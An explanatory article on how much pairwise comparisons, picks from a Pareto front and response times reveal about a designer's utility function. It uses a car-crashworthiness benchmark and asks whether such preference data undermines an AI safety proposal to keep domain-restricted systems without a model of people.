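# How much a designer's choices reveal about the designer's utility function

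## Designs, objectives and the preferences behind a choice

Multi-objective optimization is the part of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with problems whose goals conflict. A drug, for example, should work well and have few side effects, and a delivery service should be cheap, fast and reliable. Mathematics can narrow such a problem down to a set of sensible compromises, but a person has to choose among them. Much design software now infers what that person wants from their choices alone. The person either picks the better of two designs or picks one to build from a whole range. How much do these choices reveal about the person who makes them?

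### A car body with three objectives

The example throughout is a small problem from car engineering. An engineer sets the thickness, between 1 and 3 millimeters, of five reinforced members around the front of a car. Each combination of thicknesses is a *design*. An *objective* is a measured quality of a design that should be high or low. This problem has three objectives, all of which should be low. *Locating the boundaries of Pareto fronts* (2018), which uses the problem to test a search algorithm, lists them as the vehicle's mass, its deceleration in a full frontal crash, and how far the toe board (the panel in front of the driver's feet) intrudes into the cabin in an off-center crash.

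DESDEO's *Vehicle crashworthiness*, a page in the manual for an optimization software library, gives a formula for each objective in terms of the five thicknesses. By these formulas, a car with all five members 1 mm thick weighs 1,661.7 kg, scores 8.30 on the model's deceleration scale and lets the toe board come 7.1 cm into the cabin. With all five at 3 mm, the car weighs 1,704.6 kg, scores 10.55 and lets the toe board in by 10.2 cm. The thicker car is worse on all three objectives, so nobody who cares only about these objectives would build it, whatever their priorities among them.

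That comparison needed no judgment, but most do. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives the usual definition of the designs left after removing those that can be ruled out without judgment: a design is Pareto-efficient if no other attainable design is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The set of these designs is the *Pareto front*. Here are four cars on it, calculated from the DESDEO formulas, with names added for convenience.

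| Design | Thicknesses (mm) | Weight (kg) | Deceleration | Intrusion (cm) | Scores y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,661.7 | 8.30 | 7.1 | 1.00, 0.53, 0.86 |
| Middle | 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1,666.4 | 6.94 | 9.3 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.76 |
| Soft | 1, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1,675.5 | 6.14 | 26.4 | 0.59, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Rigid | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1,695.2 | 10.75 | 3.9 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

Of all possible thickness settings, Light has the lowest weight, Soft has the lowest deceleration, and Rigid has the lowest intrusion. The last column rescales each objective so that 1 is the best value among the four cars and 0 is the worst.

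This is a toy problem, and a slightly artificial one. Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite*, include it among 16 benchmark problems and warn that it does not exactly match the original design task, because its formulas come from curves that engineers fitted to a sample of crash simulations. They also list the true shape of its Pareto front as unknown, and approximate the front by pooling the best designs that various search programs found. The shape of the front affects what a choice can reveal about the designer's utility function.

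### Utility functions and weights

The person whose preferences decide which car is best is the *designer* (much of the literature says "decision maker"). A *utility function* is a rule that gives each combination of objective values a number, higher for combinations the designer prefers. The simplest is linear:

u(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₘyₘ

Here m is the number of objectives, the y's are the scores and the w's are the *weights*, which say how much each objective counts. No weight is negative, since nobody wants a heavier car for its own sake. We can also make the weights sum to one, because doubling every weight, for example, doubles every car's utility and leaves their order unchanged. Fixing the sum removes one unknown, so if a designer puts 0.5 on the car's weight and 0.3 on deceleration, intrusion must get 0.2. That leaves m − 1 free numbers, or two for the car. If the designer's utility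 really is linear, those two numbers fully describe the designer's preferences among cars.

The highest-scoring car depends on the weights given to the objectives. With equal weights, Middle scores 0.82 and Light 0.80, and the other two cars are far behind. With 0.6 on weight and 0.2 on each of the other two objectives, Light scores 0.88 and Middle 0.83. Soft scores highest with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and Rigid does so only if the designer cares about almost nothing except intrusion.

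A linear utility has a blind spot, though. Imagine a problem with two objectives and three designs on the front, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is a reasonable compromise, yet no weights will ever select it: whichever objective has the larger weight, the design that scores 1 on that objective gets at least 0.5, and the compromise always gets 0.4. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, point to this problem as a reason to prefer another form, the Chebyshev utility. In a Chebyshev utility the worst weighted shortfall decides. With 1 as the best attainable score on each objective, it reads:

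u(y) = −max { w₁(1 − y₁), …, wₘ(1 − yₘ) }

For each objective, take the distance from the best score, multiply it by the weight, and then look only at the largest of these products. The smaller it is, the better the design. Under equal weights the (0.4, 0.4) compromise now wins easily, because it falls short by 0.6 at worst and each of its rivals by 1. For every design on a Pareto front, as Ozaki and colleagues note, there are some Chebyshev weights that make it the best. (They write the function a little differently, as the smallest ratio of score to weight.)

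The linear and Chebyshev forms can rank the same two cars differently at the same weights. For the designer who puts 0.6 on the car's weight and 0.2 on each crash objective, linear utility favors Light, as above. Under the Chebyshev form, Light's worst weighted shortfall is 0.09, on deceleration, and Middle's is 0.08, on the car's weight, so Middle is preferred. A weight of 0.6 therefore means little unless the formula is specified, and software that assumes the wrong formula will infer the wrong weights even from honest answers.

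Real preferences may fit neither. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, tested their method on this same car problem with simulated designers, including one for whom each objective has a threshold, and a point lost below it lowers utility two to four times as much as a point lost above it. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, call even the existence of a function that represents someone's preferences a strong assumption, though most results in this field rest on it.

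### Why software asks for choices

The two weights are hard for a designer to give and easy to misread. Ceyhan, who builds such tools for a food-delivery company, attributes this to the scales and units of the objectives, which affect what a weight does to the final decision. On the scale in the table, equal weights mean that the designer would accept about 1.5 kg of extra mass to reduce toe-board intrusion by 1 cm. If the team removes Soft from the list because 26 cm of intrusion is far too much, and then rescales the three remaining cars, equal weights mean accepting about 6.3 kg per centimeter. A designer who had asked for equal weights would then be accepting about four times as much mass for each centimeter, even though their preferences had not changed.

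Kaliszewski and Zionts regard the full version of this approach, in which an analyst elicits a person's complete utility function before any optimization starts, as elegant but impractical. They write that many real decision makers cannot reveal such a function or may not want to. Some people may have reasons to keep their priorities private, and a method that infers those priorities from answers to innocuous-looking questions can work whether people are unable or unwilling to state them.

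The alternative is *choice feedback*, information that a person gives by choosing among options, without stating weights or scores. The two main kinds are the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person says which of two designs is better (Light or Middle, for example), and the *Pareto pick*, in which a person chooses one design from a displayed Pareto front. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Branke and colleagues, 2021) describes the pick as the standard approach when preferences are unknown; the optimizer computes an approximate front, and the person then chooses from it. This is a natural way to end a project, but a front can hold hundreds of designs, too many for a person to look at them all.

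In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) worked on tuning the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. If the system were tuned only to minimize near-collisions, it would raise the alarm too often to be useful. Somebody has to decide how many needless alerts one avoided near-collision is worth. Few people could state that number outright, so Lepird's method has experts compare pairs of designs instead. Lepird used it to bring the preferences of aviation experts from around the world into the tuning.

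Nearly everyone in the field says that comparing designs is easier than rating them. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, say that choosing the preferred of two designs is much easier than rating both, especially for someone who must stay consistent over a large set. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not test it; all the designers in their experiments are simulated. Lin and colleagues report five pilot studies at Meta in which data scientists and engineers compared pairs of outcomes that differed on four to nine measures. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds per comparison on average and got about one in ten wrong. These results show that comparisons are quick, but the pilots had no group that stated weights directly, so the claim about consistency is plausible but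 unproven on this evidence.

### From yes-or-no questions to chat

The idea of working backward from choices to weights is about fifty years old. Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius met at an institute in Brussels in 1973, according to Steuer and Zionts's history of multiple criteria decision making, *Short MCDM History*. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, had the computer ask yes-or-no questions about trade-offs to a person whose utility they took to be linear, at least implicitly. Ceyhan describes a 1971 method that showed a compromise and asked which objectives the person would relax, and a 1983 method that showed a sample of efficient designs and narrowed the range of weights around whichever the person picked. Present programs often choose each question by calculating which answer would be most useful, and Quadt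 and colleagues have run the car problem this way with a simulated Chebyshev designer and twelve comparisons. In Ceyhan's own system, the designer can type a request in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into weights or targets for the optimizer.

Zionts and Wallenius's central step is still the clearest picture of how a choice reveals anything. Kaliszewski and Zionts describe it. The computer holds a set of weights that are still possible. It picks some weights from the set, finds the best design for them, and asks the designer to compare it with a neighboring design. Whichever wins must have the higher utility, and that is an inequality which the true weights have to satisfy. Suppose our designer prefers Middle to Light. Then Middle's advantage on deceleration must outweigh what it loses on the other two objectives:

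0.30w₂ > 0.14w₁ + 0.10w₃

Since the weights sum to one, this rules out every set of weights in which deceleration gets less than about a quarter. The computer discards those, picks new weights from the rest, and asks again. The possible weights for the car form a triangle, and each answer cuts off a piece along a straight line.

The cuts rely on the assumption that the designer's utility is linear. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, an extension of the method, deals with designers whose utility is nonlinear. Such a designer's answers can produce inequalities that no set of weights satisfies, even if the designer has made no mistake, because a linear formula cannot fully represent a nonlinear utility.

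### Why the amount matters

Getting more information from each answer helps a car company, because it can ask fewer tedious questions. But it may be a problem for one proposal in AI safety. For reasons covered in a later section, some researchers suggest restricting certain powerful AI systems to a technical subject, such as materials or car bodies, and leaving them without a *human model*, meaning any part of a system that predicts what people want, approve of or do. Even complete information about steel and crash physics would not give such a *domain-restricted system* a way to choose between Light and Middle. Somebody has to tell it which car to build, and that instruction gives it data about a person.

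That raises two questions. The first is how much a designer's choices reveal about the designer's utility function, per answer and in total, which calculation can largely settle. The second is whether a system that has worked out that someone would accept 1.5 kg of steel to keep a toe board one centimeter further from a driver's feet has learned anything about people that the proposal was meant to keep from it. This question is harder and needs more than calculation.

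## How many bits one answer carries

### Entropy and mutual information

How much someone learns from an answer depends on how uncertain they were before they heard it. Information theory measures that uncertainty with *entropy*. If a quantity can take several values, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero. People usually write the entropy of a quantity with only two values as H(p), where p is the probability of one of them, so H(0.5) = 1 and H(0.1) = 0.47.

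Suppose a program's starting belief, or *prior*, is that every possible set of weights in the car designer's linear utility is equally likely. The designer would prefer Middle to Light under 51% of the possible weights. To the program, the designer's choice between the two is therefore almost as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and the answer has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit.

Entropy does not show whether the answer has anything to do with the designer's preferences, though. A bored designer who decides by tossing a coin also gives answers with 1 bit of entropy, and the program learns nothing from them. *Mutual information* corrects for this by subtracting the uncertainty that is unrelated to the weights:

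I(weights; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | weights)

The last term is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the weights. For the coin-tosser it is 1 bit, which leaves a mutual information of zero. For a designer who always answers in line with their weights it is zero, so all of the answer's entropy is information about the weights. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, use mutual information to choose the next question. They point out that it equals the average drop in the program's uncertainty about the person after an answer.

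### A ceiling for each kind of question

Since the subtracted term is never negative, an answer cannot carry more information than its own entropy, and an answer that the program could have predicted with certainty carries none. Entropy is highest, at log₂ N bits, when all N possible answers are equally likely. A pairwise comparison therefore carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a pick from N designs at most log₂ N bits. A full ranking of q designs has q! = q × (q − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(q!) bits.

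Most questions provide less information than their ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for six questions about the cars and the average information from an answer, assuming that the designer has a linear utility and makes no mistakes, and that all weights are equally likely at the start. "Thick" is the car with all five members at 3 mm, which is worse than Light on every objective.

| Question | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) | Average information (bits) |
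|---|---|---|---|
| Light or Middle? | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Light or Soft? | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Light or Rigid? | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Light or Thick? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Asking a designer to choose between Light and Rigid reveals little, because only 3% of the possible weights favor Rigid. The full ranking carries less information than it could, mainly because a linear utility can produce only 8 of the 24 orders. For example, no weights put Soft first and Light second, since Middle always comes between them. A ranking of these four cars therefore carries at most 3 bits about the weights in a designer's linear utility, whatever the prior.

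These figures are averages, and a single surprising answer can be worth more. A designer who does choose Rigid over Light rules out 97% of the possible weights at a stroke, which is worth about 5 bits. But the program will hear that answer only about once in 38 times, and the usual answer, Light, is worth 0.04 bits. To get a full bit on average, it has to find a question that the designer seems equally likely to answer either way. (A pick from a continuous front, where there is no fixed number of options to count, needs the separate treatment that it gets in the next section.)

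### What errors take away

In the pilot studies by Lin and colleagues, people got about one comparison in ten wrong. Suppose our designer has a 10% chance of answering each question wrong. Someone who knew the weights would still have H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each answer, so each answer can give at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the weights.

An error in one answer out of ten destroys almost half of the information because the program has no record of which answers are wrong. If exactly ten answers in a list of 100 are wrong, there are about 17 trillion possibilities for which ten they are, so specifying the ones to correct takes 44 bits. The list therefore carries at most 56 bits of information. For longer lists with the same error rate, the figure approaches 53 bits per 100 answers. If one answer in five is wrong, each answer carries only 0.28 bits, and if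 half are wrong, the answers carry no information.

The figure of 0.53 assumes that the designer is equally likely to make a mistake whatever their weights. People are more likely to make mistakes when the options are almost equally good, and in the model that Canal and colleagues use, the chance of choosing the better option rises gradually from one half as the gap between the two options widens. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much information is lost. If a fifth of the possible designers hardly care which of two cars they get and answer at random, while everyone else always answers correctly, the overall error rate is still 10%, but the average uncertainty that remains once the weights are known is only 0.2 bits, so an answer can carry up to 0.8 bits.

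### The ceiling for a session

What about a whole series of comparisons? If Y₁ to Y_T are the answers to T yes-or-no questions, then

I(utility function; Y₁, …, Y_T) ≤ H(Y₁, …, Y_T) ≤ H(Y₁) + … + H(Y_T) ≤ T

The first step is the same as for a single answer. The second holds because when the program could partly predict one answer from another, the answers' joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies. The third holds because a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy. In other words, T answers can produce at most 2ᵀ different records, so the program can distinguish at most 2ᵀ cases.

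The argument does not require the utility to be linear. It also holds when the program chooses each question based on earlier answers, because that choice adds no information beyond those answers. But if the designer chooses which cars to compare, that choice can also reveal information, which has to be counted separately.

Twelve comparisons, the number that Quadt and colleagues used on the car problem, therefore reveal at most 12 bits, enough to tell 4,096 cases apart. With a 10% chance of error on every answer, the limit is 6.4 bits. Canal and colleagues turn such limits into a limit on precision. They represent a person's taste as a point described by d numbers, each of which could initially lie anywhere in a range of length one. After T answers, the mean squared error of any estimate of that point, summed over the d numbers, is at least

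d × 2^(−2T/d) / (2πe)

For two unknown numbers, each answer can at best halve this lower bound. For ten, halving it takes at least five answers. After twelve answers about two unknowns, the typical error cannot be smaller than about half a percent of the range. A later section covers how close real methods get to these limits and how many extra questions are needed because of errors.

A limit on how many bits the program learns does not limit how important those bits are. One bit might settle whether a designer's weighting for the car's mass is above or below 40%. Another might settle whether a company would knowingly let the toe board come 26 cm into the cabin in exchange for a gentler deceleration. The formula gives both the same value. A small number of bits can also provide a lot of knowledge. In principle, 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

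What a program can infer from an answer also depends on the information it already has. Suppose it has detailed profiles of two customers, a racing team and a maker of family cars, and is unsure only which one it is working for. A single answer could settle that, and the matching profile might cover the customer's budget, attitude to risk and much else. The answer would still carry only 1 bit, because everything else was in the prior. A program without the profiles could not draw the same conclusions from the same answer. So for a system meant to stay ignorant of people, a cap on the number of answers is most meaningful if the system starts out ignorant.

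### Why slow answers are informative

The ceilings so far apply to the answer alone, but software can easily log how long the designer took to give it. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people take longer to choose between options they value about equally than between options they value very differently. A designer who takes two seconds to choose Middle over Light probably has a stronger preference than one who takes twenty.

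Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this regularity to work out which of two options a person prefers when choice frequencies alone cannot show it. People who face the same question repeatedly often give different answers. Economists usually model this by letting the difference in utility between the two options fluctuate around an average. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, and the average counts as their real preference. If the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the fluctuations, choice frequencies do not reveal which option has the higher average utility, however many choices the analyst observes.

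In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. Their appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. Even so, the ticket has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because when they favor the ticket they may favor it by a lot, whereas their preference for the sure payment is always fairly mild.

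Response times can reveal this kind of imbalance, because strong momentary preferences produce fast answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if, for every cut-off time, option x is chosen at least as often as option y among the answers given before it, then x has at least as high an average utility as y. The result holds as long as larger momentary differences lead to faster answers, whatever the shape of the fluctuations.

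The rule is sometimes inconclusive. In the lottery example, the sure payment is chosen more often overall, but all the very fastest answers are for the ticket, so the rule favors neither option. An analyst who used response times would avoid the wrong conclusion but would not reach the right one. When the fluctuations are symmetric, as most standard models assume, the rule always identifies the true preference. It still does if independent random noise distorts the recorded times, at least in models where the fluctuations can take any size.

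If the fluctuations are symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two options that the person has never compared. Suppose the designer chooses Middle over Light slowly, and Middle over Soft quickly. The choices alone show that both cars lose to Middle, but not which of them is better. The times suggest that Light is closer to Middle in utility, so the designer prefers Light to Soft. For people whose answers vary, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out exactly which times to compare. If someone chooses Middle in a fraction p of the trials, the right figure is the time within which a share (1 − p)/p of their Middle answers arrive. At p = 0.8, that is the time within which the fastest quarter of those answers arrive. Comparing average times could give the wrong result.

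### How a recorded time raises the ceiling

A comparison carries at most 1 bit because its record has only two possible values. If software also records the response time and sorts it into eight equally likely intervals, each record has up to 16 possible values, and the limit rises to 4 bits. Measuring the time in milliseconds raises the limit further. The gain in information about the designer's utility is much smaller, because most of the variation in response times is unrelated to it.

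*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain from response times using the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. In this model, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts toward the better option at a rate equal to the difference in utility. The person answers when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold for either option. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals the first option's utility minus the second's, up to a constant factor that depends on how cautious the person is.

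The table shows what their formulas imply when a designer answers the same comparison many times. Time is measured in units of the average decision time for an exact tie. The last column is the number of answers the program needs if it ignores decision times, divided by the number it needs if it uses them, to measure the difference in utility to the same precision.

| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the better car | Average decision time | Extra answers needed without times |
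|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 1.0× |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8× |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34× |

When the difference in utility between two cars grows from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing the better car hardly changes, and a program that records only choices would need hundreds of answers to detect the change. The average decision time, however, falls by almost a third. Near a tie, choices are sensitive to small differences in utility, while decision times hardly change. Decision times therefore add the most information when the designer has strong preferences, and very little when the designer is close to indifferent. Software that has already closely estimated a designer's weights, and keeps asking about near-ties, would gain little from timing the answers.

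Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a more general version for linear utilities. As preferences get stronger, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. Their result applies even if the program can't control which questions people answer, so it could be relevant to a company with old logs of its engineers' decisions.

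### Tests with simulated and real times

Much of the evidence that response times help comes from simulated people. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person in three earlier experiments, in which 42, 31 and 39 people had chosen between snacks or gambles over food. They used the fitted models to simulate new choices and response times, and a program tried to find each simulated person's favorite option within a fixed total answering time. In all three datasets, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times. It did about as well when it did not know how much of each response time the person had spent taking in the question. But the simulated people follow the same model that the estimator assumes, so the results show what response times could add under favorable conditions. Sawarni and colleagues also simulate the response times in their experiments, including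 one on a real collection of images.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used the real response times of the 42 people in the food-gamble experiment. They trained a small language model on data from most of these people and tested how well it predicted the others' choices. Given 16 of a new person's choices, the model predicted further ones correctly 63.1% of the time, and 70.5% when it was also given how long each of the 16 had taken. With only four choices, adding response times improved accuracy much less, from 58.1% to 60.5%. This is decent evidence that real response times carry information about preferences, though it comes from one small experiment with simple questions.

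Response times were less useful in a larger test by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*. Because some people are simply faster than others, their method ranks each person's choices separately, from fastest to slowest, and trains a model to give the fast ones larger differences in utility. On artificial data with simulated times, it needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a standard method that used choices alone. But on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses written by language models, the recorded times were useless. The researchers suspect that these times were a poor measure of how long each choice took, since participants also had to rate the strength of their preference, score several qualities and justify their choice.

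A designer comparing two cars in an engineering office may similarly open a drawing, ask a colleague or answer the phone, and the software would record all of it as thinking time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that researchers will have to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading. They also note that people reject an obviously inferior option quickly even if the difference in utility is small, so a fast answer does not always indicate a strong preference.

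Other records may reveal more than response times do. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that the level of agreement among them was a better measure of how strong a preference was. Using it raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. People's own statements about whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that pupil size, blood pressure and brain activity might also be informative. The limit of T bits for T comparisons therefore applies only to a system that receives the answers and no other information about the person who gave them.

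## What one pick from a Pareto front reveals

One pick from a Pareto front can reveal more information when there are more designs to choose from, up to almost 10 bits for 1,000 designs. If the front is a continuous curve, there is no upper limit, and one exact pick can reveal every weight in a linear utility function, depending on the shape of the front.

### Reading the weights from a slope

Take two objectives, scored so that higher is better, and suppose that the front is a quarter circle:

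y₁² + y₂² = 1, with y₁ and y₂ at least zero

Each design on it has an angle θ between 0° and 90°, and its scores are y₁ = cos θ and y₂ = sin θ. For a designer with a linear utility, the design at angle θ is worth w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ. At the best design, a tiny change in the angle neither raises nor lowers this value, so its derivative is zero:

−w₁ sin θ + w₂ cos θ = 0

This gives w₁/w₂ = cos θ / sin θ. Since the weights sum to one, a single pick determines both. A designer who picks the design at 30°, which scores 0.87 and 0.50, must have weights of 0.63 and 0.37.

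A plot of the two objectives shows the same result. Designs that a linear designer likes equally lie on a straight line with slope −w₁/w₂, and lines further from the origin are better. The best attainable design is where the furthest line that still reaches the front touches it, and there the line and the front have the same slope. Anyone who knows the shape of the front can therefore measure its slope at the chosen design to get the ratio of the weights.

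With three objectives, the front is a surface, and a plane replaces the line. The surface has two independent slopes at each point, and there are two free weights, so one pick still determines all the weights. If the front is an eighth of a sphere, a designer who picks the design scoring 0.60, 0.64 and 0.48 has weights of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28.

### How precise the weights are

Software can show only a limited number of designs, so suppose it shows N, evenly spaced along the quarter circle. The designer picks the one nearest to their ideal angle, so the pick narrows that angle to a range as wide as the gap between neighboring designs.

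| Designs shown | Gap between neighbors | First weight, if the pick is at 30° | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10° | 0.588 to 0.682 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.9° | 0.630 to 0.638 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.09° | 0.6336 to 0.6344 | 9.9 |

The last column assumes that all weights are equally likely at the start. Showing ten times as many designs makes the range about ten times narrower, which adds 3.3 bits.

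These figures also assume that the designer can find the very best of 1,000 nearly identical designs, which is hard because utility hardly changes near its peak. If the ideal angle is 30°, a designer who settles for 25° or 35° loses only 0.4% of the utility. If a designer accepts any design within 1% of the best utility, a pick at 30° fits a first weight anywhere from 0.56 to 0.71 and carries about 2.5 bits, even with 1,000 designs on the screen. Paying attention to differences ten times smaller would add only about 1.7 bits. So "a few bits" is a fair description of a casual pick, but that limit comes from how carefully the person chooses rather than from the question.

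### Corners, flat stretches and dents

Now suppose the front consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.7, 0.7) and the other from (0.7, 0.7) to (1, 0). A linear designer whose first weight is between 0.3 and 0.7 will pick the corner where the segments meet. With a lower first weight the best design is (0, 1), and with a higher one it is (1, 0). The front contains infinitely many designs, but apart from ties a linear designer will pick one of these three. If all weights are equally likely, the pick carries 1.6 bits of information about the weights on average.

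Corners are common in engineering because designs run into limits. Light, for example, has every member at its minimum thickness. By the formulas for the car, any linear designer who puts at least 70% of the weight on mass would pick Light, even if every possible combination of thicknesses were available. We therefore couldn't tell from this choice whether a designer had put 75% or 95% of the weight on mass.

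Asking a designer to make the same choice again does not reveal more about the utility function. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, study people who face the same decision repeatedly, such as a patient who keeps a food diary for months. They prove that when the objective is linear and the feasible set is bounded by flat faces, randomly drawn weights almost always have a single best decision, which lies at a corner. A range of weights fits that decision (with some exceptions when the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one), and observing it again cannot narrow the range. The diary can therefore show the patient's usual diet very precisely and still be consistent with many different priorities.

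The flat stretches between corners cause the opposite problem. Every design strictly between (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) fits a first weight of exactly 0.3, but a designer with that weight likes all the designs on the segment equally, so where they pick along it reveals nothing more.

*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) proves that, on a front of any shape and for almost every set of positive weights, all the designs that are best under those weights have the same scores. With two objectives, there are at most countably many exceptional weight ratios. The front here has two, at first weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A program should therefore treat a pick of (0.35, 0.85), from the middle of a flat stretch, as more likely to come from a nonlinear utility or a careless choice than from a first weight of exactly 0.3.

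The (0.4, 0.4) compromise from earlier, which no linear weights select, lies in a dent, where the front bends inward. If the whole front is a dent, such as a quarter circle that bows toward the origin from (1, 0) through (0.29, 0.29) to (0, 1), a linear designer will always pick one of the two ends, so the pick carries at most 1 bit of information. The slope rule fails on this front. The slope at (0.29, 0.29) matches equal weights, but a designer with equal weights would score that design at 0.29 and either end at 0.50, which makes it the worst design on the front for them. The derivative of the score along the front is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a program that relies on the slope has to check which one it has found.

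Bernreuther, Dellnitz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* that varying the weights is sure to reach every efficient design only if all the objectives are convex, which roughly means that each one curves upward like a bowl. The car's deceleration formula is not convex, so the Pareto front may well have dents. A careful pick from a dent reveals that the designer's utility is not linear.

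### The same pick from different designers

Even on the smooth quarter circle, the step from a pick to a set of weights depends on the assumed formula. Three designers with different kinds of utility could all pick the design at 30°:

| Utility | Formula | First weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ | 0.63 |
| Multiplicative | y₁ to the power w₁, times y₂ to the power w₂ | 0.75 |
| Chebyshev | −max { w₁(1 − y₁), w₂(1 − y₂) } | 0.79 |

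The best design on this front under the Chebyshev utility is the one where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, so the Chebyshev figure comes from solving w₁(1 − cos θ) = w₂(1 − sin θ). Ozaki and colleagues use a different version of the Chebyshev utility, the smallest ratio of score to weight, which would give 0.63. That matches the linear figure only because this front is part of a circle.

At the chosen design, the linear and multiplicative designers would both give up a small amount of the first score in exchange for 1.73 times as much of the second. This rate is the slope of the front at 30°, and any designer who picks that design must have the same rate if their utility changes smoothly. The Chebyshev utility has a kink there. Its designer would not accept a loss on either objective, however large the gain on the other, so the slope does not describe their preferences.

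Unlike the weights, a rate of exchange in kilograms per centimeter stays the same when the team rescales its objectives, but it is valid only near the chosen design. The linear designer would choose (1, 0) over (0.5, 0.5) and the multiplicative designer would choose the reverse, a difference that their shared pick from the front did not reveal.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

*Inverse optimization* takes decisions that people have already made and infers which objective would make them the best available. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, list earlier uses, from the goals clinicians balance in radiation therapy to the priorities behind political gerrymandering. *Inverse multiobjective optimization* does this for problems with several objectives. Its data are often picks from a front, but the picks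 may be noisy and come from many people, and the analyst may not know everything about the front.

Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, assume that everyone faces the same problem but has their own weights in a linear utility. Some parameter of the problem is unknown, such as the returns a financial analyst expects from various shares. Their method looks for the parameter value that brings the observed decisions as close as possible to efficient ones. For a candidate value, it samples possible weights, computes the best decision for each, and matches every observed decision to the nearest of these. It then adjusts the parameter to reduce the average squared distance. The matching also gives an estimate of each person's weights.

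One test used 10,000 simulated investors who balanced return against risk. Their weights on return averaged 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The method estimated an average of 0.5012 and a standard deviation of 0.1013 from their portfolios. These estimates are very accurate, but the simulated investors followed the model exactly, apart from some rounding of their portfolios.

Dong and Zeng also work out when such estimates can be trusted. They call a problem identifiable at a parameter value if no other value produces a set of efficient decisions that includes every decision efficient at that value. Recovering the weights also requires that different weights always lead to different decisions, a condition that fails at corners. In another of their tests, with 50,000 simulated decisions, the recovered weights matched the true ones except near the two ends of the range, where people with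 different weights ran into the same limits and made the same decision.

The first condition can fail even for smooth, convex objectives. Dong and Zeng construct two problems with different objectives but the same set of efficient decisions. The same decision can imply a weight of 0.5 on the first objective in one problem and 0.6 in the other. An analyst who does not know which problem people are solving cannot tell which weight is right, even after observing any number of their decisions.

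Dixit and colleagues applied inverse optimization to the decisions of expert planners at a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products. They used 50 of 70 past production plans to infer weights on seven possible objectives, assuming that the planners minimized a weighted sum. The plans covered different levels of demand and stock. Each new situation presents a different front, so it can rule out weights that fit the earlier decisions. The inferred weight on the cost of holding stock was zero, which surprised the researchers. An expert planner confirmed that the planners never calculate that cost and instead try to keep stock within set ranges.

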